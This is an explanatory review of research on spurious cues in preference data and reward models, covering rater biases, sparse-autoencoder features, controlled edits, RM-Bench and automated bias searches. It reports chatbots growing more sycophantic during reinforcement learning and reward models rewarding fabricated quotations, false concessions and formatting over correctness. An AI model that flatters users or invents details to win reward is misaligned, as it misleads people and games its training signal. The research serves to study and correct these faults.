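When two answers differed in agreeability, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and LMArena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These figures are not adjusted for length or correctness, which a regression could control for.

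Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and LMArena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is a fault, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in LMArena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions affect raters' choices, since visitors to LMArena may pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment asks people to think about values.

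The 2023 finding holds up as a weak tendency that varies between datasets, and the labels offer little evidence that raters everywhere reward flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reasons to reward agreement, and a model trained on their choices may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

### Finding features without a list

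Testing a fixed list of cues cannot reveal one that nobody suspected. To find such cues, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model read preference pairs and propose principles that might explain the choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder instead.

The first step is to find how paired answers consistently differ. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style, and Movva and colleagues subtract one vector from the other. In the egg example, subtraction would cancel most of the shared advice and leave the cheerful opening and the sentences about breakfast. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from a dictionary of only 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. Each feature is a direction in the space of differences, and the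 sign of its value shows which answer has more of the property. They train a separate autoencoder for each dataset, without using the raters' choices.

In the second step, a language model is given five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model, given only the description, marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with its activations. Of the 224 features, 160 passed, but the correlation averaged only 0.33, so a description is a rough guide to what activates a feature. For example, two of the Reddit features have similar descriptions but opposite effects. "Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises an answer's chance of winning by 29 points, while "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by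 10.

The third step brings in the choices. For each feature $j$ with activation $z_j$, a logistic regression estimates

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ separates the effect of the feature from that of length, which also means that the results say little about length itself. (The $\beta_j$ here is a regression weight, unrelated to the penalty $\beta$ in training.) Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, meaning the difference in A's predicted chance of winning between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does. An effect of +20 points corresponds to winning roughly 60% of such comparisons.

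### What the seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. Of the 160 features, 98 predicted the choices at a strict significance level. The table gives one strong positive and one strong negative effect for each dataset, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Origin | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
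|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers for Anthropic | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| PRISM | Participants in conversations about values | Informative answers of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14) |
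| Reddit | Upvotes on forum replies | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Comparisons about safety | Reflective, essay-style answers (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Mixed data for training the Tulu 3 chatbots | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal answers (−34) |

Many of these features are at least partly about substance. The clearest surface cue is structured formatting. Movva and colleagues found only two preferences that were consistent across the datasets, one for structured formatting and one for direct answers that stay on topic.

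Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same features. Several features helped responses in some datasets and hurt them in others. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but was the most heavily penalised of these features in PRISM. Raters in HH-RLHF preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, whereas on LMArena refusal had the largest negative effect of any feature. Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets, and a reward model that fits one score to all of them may cancel out opposing preferences or combine them unpredictably.

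Part of the difference between PRISM and Community Alignment comes from the answers raters saw. PRISM's answers come from 21 chatbots and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt and was instructed to express diverse values, so the answers differ more in content. Raters can only express preferences about features that vary between the answers they see, so they may still care about a feature that doesn't show up in their choices.

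### Checks against human judgement

Some annotators for Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose an answer, and the method never used these explanations. A language model checked whether the explanations for 5,000 pairs mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features therefore reflect reasons that people give, though the high rate for random features shows that broad descriptions can easily match.

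Three machine learning researchers from outside the project then rated 47 features that predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding the data. The raters judged whether each description was clear and useful, not whether it correctly described the feature.

Predicting raters' choices is a stricter test of the features. Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Regressions on the autoencoder's features averaged 0.672, and fine-tuned reward models averaged 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. They therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the method uses only the answers. Adding information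 about how answer and prompt interact raised the AUC of a regression on the full embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF, but made little difference on average across datasets.

Movva and colleagues' method finds more predictive features than its predecessor, *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They took the top ten features from each method on five datasets, and 43 of the 50 from their method significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of 50 from the older one. The older method tended to produce general principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and missed LMArena raters' preference for formatting.

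### Raters' tastes and developers' intentions

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost heavily (−34 points). The annotators probably weren't hostile to sustainability, since 75% placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. For example, one user wanted ideas for a formal outfit and got advice to rent or buy second-hand. The raters were apparently penalising irrelevance, which developers would want. But because sustainability is a proxy for irrelevance in this data, a reward model could fit the same choices by penalising any mention of sustainability, and would then give a lower score to a good answer to a question about the environment.

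The preference for lists over prose looks more like a real taste, though people differ on it. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary between annotators, and the effect of lists varied by far the most. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, even though the average preference for lists is the strongest in the dataset. Whether a reward model should favour lists therefore depends on what its developers want. They could follow the majority, adapt to each user, or, if they care only about content, treat the preference as spurious.

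On LMArena, voters' preferences about refusals conflicted with what most developers intend. In the pairs where the refusal feature was most active, one response generally refused a sexual, violent or otherwise harmful request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. They were presumably expressing what they wanted, so measuring their preferences better would not remove the conflict.

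Movva and colleagues ranked the LMArena pairs by the strength of the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the top pairs, and trained a small reward model on the result. They tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to pick one good answer out of four. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, while accuracy on the other subsets stayed within the margin of error. This is more than a correlation, because the researchers altered the labels and the reward model changed. A safe reward model would still need to be right much more than half the time.

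The swaps also changed LMArena's public ranking of chatbots, which is calculated from the votes. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Surface patterns in a benchmark

RewardBench 2 also has surface cues. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for them with short computer programs. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "more than 300 words", each with a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The code always gives the same answer for the same text, whereas a language model's label may vary, but it can detect only properties that can be expressed in code.

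Ravuru and Srivastava measure each pattern's link to the labels with an odds ratio. If a share $p_1$ of the answers with the pattern were rejected, and a share $p_0$ of those without it, then

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means the pattern is unrelated to the label. A pattern is kept only if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. In the Focus subset, 82% of answers longer than 300 words were rejected, and the odds ratio was 6.39. The odds of rejection were therefore 0.82/0.18, or 4.6, for these answers and 4.6/6.39, or 0.71, for shorter ones, which means about 42% of the shorter answers were rejected. The table's last column is calculated the same way.

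| Subset | Patterns kept | Example | Label | Odds ratio | Share with pattern | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 42% |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Maths | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% | 24% |
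| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% | 72% |
| Precise instruction-following | 0 | None | | | | |

In the Factuality row, section headers nearly double an answer's chance of being chosen, yet most answers with headers are still rejected. The odds ratio is therefore best read alongside the other columns.

In Focus, nine of the ten strongest patterns concern layout or length. Many of the 163 patterns overlap, such as "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words". The odds ratios are also not adjusted for one another, so the effect of bullet points (odds ratio 6.11) may largely be an effect of length. Rejected answers in Focus tend to be longer and more heavily formatted, whereas raters on LMArena favor lists. A reward model that penalized long, heavily formatted answers could therefore do well on Focus without evaluating their content.

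In the Safety subset, apologetic refusals nearly determine the label. When the prompt involved personal information and the answer contained a refusal phrase, raters chose the answer essentially every time. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 161 for this pattern. If raters chose every such answer, the uncorrected odds ratio would be infinite, so the figure probably reflects a small-sample correction and is not a precise measure of the effect.

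A refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request, so this pattern is partly the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. The apology is a surface cue, since a chatbot can refuse without apologising, but the two usually occur together. A reward model that had learned only to favour the wording of refusals would also improve on these safety questions, which may explain some of the rise to 46.2% when the LMArena labels were swapped.

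None of the 95 patterns proposed for precise instruction-following survived. Either the subset has no surface cues, or it has cues that the programs could not express. Ravuru and Srivastava say their method cannot distinguish between the two.

### From the labels to a trained model

Ravuru and Srivastava tested trained models on natural language inference, an older task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten patterns that predicted the labels in the training data, had a language model remove each pattern from example sentences without changing the correct answer, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. They did not test any reward model on the patterns from RewardBench 2.

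Models trained on the same data can differ in how much they rely on a cue that correlates strongly with a label. In a comparison of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with the same training data, removing any of three patterns with odds ratios between 3.4 and 8.1 lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by an average of 7 to 10 points. The effect on RoBERTa was under 3 points and not statistically significant.

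The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, pairs a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. It failed the test for both classifiers, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses the cue. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because they had only 27 edited examples and the average drop of about 7 points was similar to that for patterns that passed.

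Movva and colleagues note that their regressions cannot establish what caused a rater's choice, though a reward model can learn a correlated feature whether or not it caused the choice.

Optimising for a reward model trained on labels that favour a cue may not make the cue more common. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model partly on the HH-RLHF choices that favoured agreement. When Sharma and colleagues used this reward model for best-of-$N$ selection, the chatbot less often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating these mistakes became more common. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the effects were mixed because the reward model favours several properties, not just agreement.

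## Evidence from controlled edits to responses

Controlled edits directly test which cues a trained reward model uses. In the egg example, a researcher could delete the cheerful opening from answer B and score it again. If the score drops from 1.1 to 0.9, the opening accounts for half of B's 0.4 lead over answer A. The two versions of B are a counterfactual pair, two responses meant to differ in only one property.

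One pair could be a fluke, so researchers average over many. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, borrow a definition from the statistics of clinical trials, the average treatment effect. For a property $W$ it is

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big],$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are the same response with and without the property.

Fein and colleagues used a template to add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to knowledge and reasoning questions, without changing the answers themselves. They accepted that a reward model might score a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one, but they wanted a hedged correct answer to score above a wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer to score above a confident wrong one. All five reward models they tested usually scored the confident wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. When the correct answer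 was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The models are recent, and one led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

### Why a rewrite changes more than it should

A template can't make an answer more technical or less flattering, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite it. The model tends to make other changes too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change only the target property.

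To see how much this matters, they chose a property that should not affect the reward, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The table gives the rewards for two of these reviews. The first rewrite switches the opening letter between vowel and consonant, and the second switches it back.

| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
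|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typing errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The naive estimate compares the two originals and puts the effect of a vowel at −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. Both estimates are wrong, because the reward model was reacting to the typing errors. Reber and colleagues instead compare the first rewrite with the second:

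$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the property} \\ r(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - r(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite that adds the property and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is one that removes it. For the two reviews, $\delta$ is 0 and −0.1, which averages to −0.05. As the researchers added more errors, this estimate stayed close to zero over the whole set of reviews, while the other two moved further from zero.

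The reason it works is easy to see if the reward splits into two parts, $f(w,z) + g(\xi)$. The first part depends on the property $w$ and on whatever the rewriter leaves alone, $z$. The second depends on the things it may alter by accident, $\xi$, such as spelling. The difference between two rewrites is then

$$f(1,z) - f(0,z) + g(\xi') - g(\xi'').$$

If the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting, the last two terms cancel on average. The proof must therefore assume that these changes do not depend on the direction and do not interact with the rest of the reward.

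Spelling plausibly meets the first assumption, but length may not, because lengthening an answer tends to add facts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates added length with a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds a recommendation to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day, and a second rewrite would not cancel that difference.

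When Reber and colleagues applied their method to leading reward models of 2024, they found much smaller length effects than the naive comparison did. They suggest that the "length bias" in earlier reports may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. This seems too strong as a general conclusion, since Fein and colleagues found length effects in all five of their models by editing responses. But Fein and colleagues compared original solutions with a single rewrite, so part of the newer models' penalty for long solutions could be due to the rewriter's prose.

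### Five properties compared with human judgement

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed the same pairs of edited answers to reward models and to people to judge which effects on the reward are faults. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the property, then rewrote that version to weaken the property. The two rewrites made up the pair, as in RATE.

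Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the questions were about research on language processing, and the researchers judged the pairs themselves. The vague answers differ in content as well as wording, because the rewriter had instructions to mention many aspects without giving detail. Vagueness is therefore not strictly a surface cue, and preferring it is more clearly a fault than preferring lists.

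The four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs from the developer Skywork, scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 33.7%. The models favoured the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. They favoured the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than the human judges. They favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people favoured it too. On sycophancy, the models favoured the more agreeable version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Three chatbots acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75–85% of cases.

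Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a model's choice contradicted the human majority on the same pair, which they call miscalibration. The rate averaged 39.4% across the five properties, only a little better than the 50% expected by chance. It was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, but 12.6% for structure.

The human majorities were unreliable for length and sycophancy. On average, 71.9% of votes on a length pair and 74.1% on a sycophancy pair agreed with the majority. Three raters choosing at random would average about 75%, since one of the three is usually outvoted. No reward model could have matched such majorities closely. For length, the comparison of overall rates (60.1% against 33.7%) is better evidence than the pair-by-pair disagreement. The majorities on structure and vagueness are more reliable, with average agreement of 80.7% and 85.7%.

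Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to find where the preferences came from. Raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. On the edited pairs, the properties had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data.

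The figures support this only in part. A choice rate of 65.5% corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. A reward model that had learned exactly this gap would still score the structured version higher in every pair of otherwise equal answers. So a jump from 65.5% to 89.5% is about what we would expect without any amplification. For jargon, the models favoured the edited version less often than the training labels did. The large gap there arises because people rejected jargon in about four pairs out of five once it was the main difference between the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a property makes it more noticeable.

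### Repair by adding edited pairs

The same technique can produce training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted property and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer only. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per property, sometimes mixed with ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

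| Property | Favouring the edited version | Contradicting the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The models had favoured structure and sycophancy no more than people did, so reducing that preference could only widen the gap between the models and people.

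This risk arises because the unwanted property appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs, so training on them pushes the reward model to penalise it even after the original preference has gone. The ties that Moya and colleagues proposed, with the winner chosen at random, are meant to bring the property's weight to zero instead. The edited pairs suit a property that developers are sure they want less of, though someone still has to decide when to stop.

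### RM-Bench

Combining edits to style with edits to substance can show which of the two affects a reward model's scores more. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. Earlier benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer for most prompts. In the chat part, the incorrect answer is the correct one with factual errors added.

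Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison counts as easy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

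Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. One public reward model scored three answers as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short, says the cat illustrates superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" for "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a clause on how paradoxical quantum mechanics is | No | 4.66 |

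Getting the physics right raised the score by 0.01, and adding the extra clause raised it by 0.19. If these effects add up, then in the easy comparison, a correct answer with the extra clause would score 4.67 and beat the short wrong answer by 0.20. In the normal comparison, where both answers are short, the correct one wins by 0.01. In the hard comparison, the short correct answer scores 0.18 below the wrong answer with the extra clause, so the reward model prefers the wrong answer.

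| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, yet on the hard comparisons it scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and far below in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%). The SOLAR model, by contrast, does better when the wrong answer is the elaborate one, which suggests a bias towards plain answers. High accuracy on the hard comparisons alone therefore does not prove that a reward model attends to content. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a model that attends to content should score well at all three levels.

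The difference matters when researchers use the benchmark to judge corrections for length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* found that existing corrections consistently raised accuracy on the hard comparisons and lowered it on the easy ones. Its own method, which suppresses neurons, largely avoided the drop on easy comparisons. A flat penalty on length would produce this trade-off without making the reward model any better at detecting errors.

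These scores are two years old, and reward models have changed since. RM-Bench is still in use, for example in *RightDiff* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), which both train generative reward models. Both average accuracy over the difficulty levels, which partly hides a style bias in either direction, because the bias helps on the easy comparisons and hurts on the hard ones. Results from other edits indicate that newer models are better but still have the problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) altered answers to introduce various biases and measured how susceptible different judges were. Two second-generation Skywork models had an average susceptibility rate of 11.4%, and over 20% for the worst kinds of bias.

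### Searches that need no prior suspicion

All of these tests began with a property somebody already suspected. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) didn't need to start with one because they scored every possible answer, which is feasible if the answer is a single token. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten public reward models score each token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

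The rankings differed a good deal, even between models from the same developer. One of that developer's models put "LOVE" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012, near the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom. Another ranked "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code last. Both gave very low scores to words for minority groups, and the second scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected or unsafe answers of the training data. If so, these words have become proxy features, much as sustainability was a proxy for irrelevance in Community Alignment.

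Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for whether a word is positive or negative, the researchers still found this pattern in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the wording of the question.

Most of these differences are not evidence of a surface cue, because words such as "love" and "freedom" differ in content. But the lists contain a few almost perfect counterfactual pairs. The model that ranked "freedom" first scored "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap of 0.97 means that the capitalised version would win 72% of comparisons. The method can't establish whether capitals have the same effect in a full-length answer, because the number of possible answers grows far too quickly with length.

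In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use a language model to suggest possible biases in how a reward model scores answers of normal length. The language model reads sampled answers with their rewards and proposes properties that might explain the high scores. A second language model edits answers to add or remove each property. The researchers record the average change in reward and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the property. A property counts as a bias if it raises the reward but the judge prefers the version without it. A language model then proposes variations on the most promising candidates for the next round.

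They applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. One line of candidates began with a typo in a sampled answer to a question about politics.

| Round | Property added | Change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
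| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Triple spaces were an unexpected cue, and their effect also appeared for most, though not all, other topics that called for conversational text. A more worrying result came from questions about invented events. The search had found fabricated quotations from officials, so the researchers tested made-up details in general. These raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

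Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 passed on new prompts with three different rewriters. Using three reduces the risk that one rewriter's habits explain the result, but habits shared by all three could still explain it. One chatbot judged which candidates were undesirable, followed by a manual check. The 17 still included suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional, which many developers would want.

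Some biases also depend on the kind of request. The Skywork model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so an audit on general prompts would have missed this bias. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model to see whether the first step would find them. It found them even when other influences on the reward were much larger, as long as some sampled answers had the relevant property and others did not. The search found biases in only 7 of 20 topics, so it probably missed some.

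Two similar systems use explanations to suggest possible biases. *BiasScope* (2026) collects a chatbot judge's explanations of its own mistakes, and a second model extracts possible biases from them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's scores and discards those that edits do not support. It used 50 response pairs to identify six candidate mechanisms, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty.

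### From the score to the policy

A well-made edit shows that the score depends on a property, but not that a policy trained on the reward will adopt it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap of 0.41 for triple spaces would multiply their odds by at most $e^{4.1}$, about 60. If the reference model used them in one answer in a million, the trained policy would use them in at most about 60 in a million. For this reason, Wang and colleagues accept that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found. A policy is more likely to learn to invent details, because chatbots already do this and the reward gap is much larger.

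Conversely, a reward model can pass the editing test and still favour the property in use. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a bias towards answers containing the word "AI". On pairs of answers written to have similar content, a reward model trained on biased data scored the one with the word above the one without it 76.9% of the time. Four outside reward models gave the version with the word slightly lower scores on average and so looked unbiased. Yet when the researchers used such models for best-of-$N$ selection, the sampled answers containing "AI" had the higher average reward. Presumably those answers had other qualities that the models rewarded, so selecting for those qualities also selected for the word. Controlled edits remove this association, so they can't be used to predict its effect on selection.

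Liu and colleagues compared the RM-Bench scores of four reward models with the performance of policies trained on them. Reward models with higher accuracy on the hard chat comparisons produced policies whose ratings depended less on style. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, policy performance had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench score and 0.21 with RewardBench score. With so few reward models, the 0.55 correlation falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so it is only weak evidence that editing tests are useful for choosing a reward model.

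*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the policy onto another cue or makes its answers worse, because the policy will write answers outside that set and the repaired reward may be wrong about them. The paper surveys 30 published repairs and finds that none were reported with the evidence needed to rule out these failures. It recommends applying best-of-$N$ selection or training to at least two different starting policies, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the answers they produce.

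## Evidence from inside the reward model: finding features and switching them off

Editing a text nearly always changes more than one property, so researchers can leave the text as it is and change the reward model's activations instead. For answer B in the egg example, they would look for an internal feature that is active on the cheerful opening, set it to zero, and let the rest of the network compute the score as usual. If the score fell, the network had been using that feature.

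This is an ablation, and it gives direct evidence of what the reward depends on inside the network. But the researcher still has to find the feature among tens of thousands, work out what it responds to, and make sure that the ablation removes nothing else.

### Features in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a public reward model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J and trained on the HH-RLHF pairs. They trained sparse autoencoders on six of its layers, each with about 32,000 features. From roughly 160,000 pairs, they kept the 2,000 with the largest reward gap in favor of the chosen answer.

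Ablating every feature one at a time would take tens of thousands of runs, so they first estimated the effects with attribution patching. For a feature with strength $z_i$, the estimate is

$$r(z) - r(z \text{ with } z_i = 0) \;\approx\; z_i\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives this slope for every feature at once. The estimate is exact only if the reward changes in a straight line as the feature weakens. If the reward were $z^2$ and the feature had strength 2, removing the feature would lower the reward by 4, but the slope at full strength is 4, so the formula gives $4 \times 2 = 8$. Averaging the slope at several points between zero and full strength reduces the error, and Riggs and Brinkmann used four steps. They then ablated each of the 300 features with the largest estimates, which took about a hundredth as much computation as ablating all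 32,000.

They then wrote short test answers to check what the most interesting features responded to.

| Features active on | Effect on reward | Result of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | Reward rose wherever the feature was active, but part of the gap remained |
| Repeated text | Lowers it | Two features together nearly closed the gap on one prompt, but not across several |
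| Parts of web addresses | Lowers it | Five features together did not close the gap |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raises it | Four features together closed the gap in only two versions |
| Conceding an error | Raises it | Three features together removed much of the gain, but not all |

Some test answers show how crude the scoring was. When "I don't know" was the intended answer, it scored −7.19, lower than the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France and lower than a joke about the user's mother. An invented web address also scored lower than the fact about Paris. A correct answer scored higher if the chatbot added "Thank you. No problem!", and higher still if it told the user "You're right" and admitted a mistake it had not made. Conceding also raised the score on questions about *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

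Features that were active on film titles and famous names also affected the reward, but Riggs and Brinkmann could not write test answers that exploited them. They guess that these features belong to a group that responds to items in a list, but they did not test this.

The gaps that remained after ablation have at least two explanations. One is that the dictionary splits a single property among several features. After the main feature for repetition was ablated, another remained that was active on punctuation following repeated text. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with the first, well above the 0.016 or so that is typical of two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. For web addresses, one feature responded to the characters after "https", another to the slash after ".com", and so on for each component. Another explanation is that the test answers differed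 in more than the target property. Some had a full stop and others did not, and the reward model gave higher scores to answers with punctuation.

Splitting can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a reward model subtracts 2 points if either of two repetition features is active. When both are active, ablating one changes nothing, so a search that ablates one feature at a time would miss both. Finding no effect is therefore poor evidence that the reward doesn't depend on a feature, though a large effect is still good evidence that it does.

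### Objections to the study

The study appeared as a forum post, and readers in the comments questioned how much it shows. One asked what the autoencoders add, since developers can already look through high-scoring answers, guess that length or thanks raises the score, and test the guess by adding either to an answer. Riggs replied that features can suggest guesses and also isolate effects. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length may also delete its final full stop, and the feature activations would reveal this. But Riggs had not compared the two approaches, and doubted that the method as it stood could find spurious features across a large dataset. The automated search by Wang and colleagues later found triple spaces and fabricated quotations without looking inside a reward model, which supports the reader's point.

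A second reader found the features suspiciously superficial, since many web addresses are useful and penalizing all of them matches nobody's preferences well. The reader wondered whether the autoencoder could capture only simple features and was missing subtler ones that compensate for them. Riggs blamed the reward model, which was built on an old language model and was poor at separating chosen from rejected answers. Riggs would have been very surprised to find the same faults in a reward model for ChatGPT.

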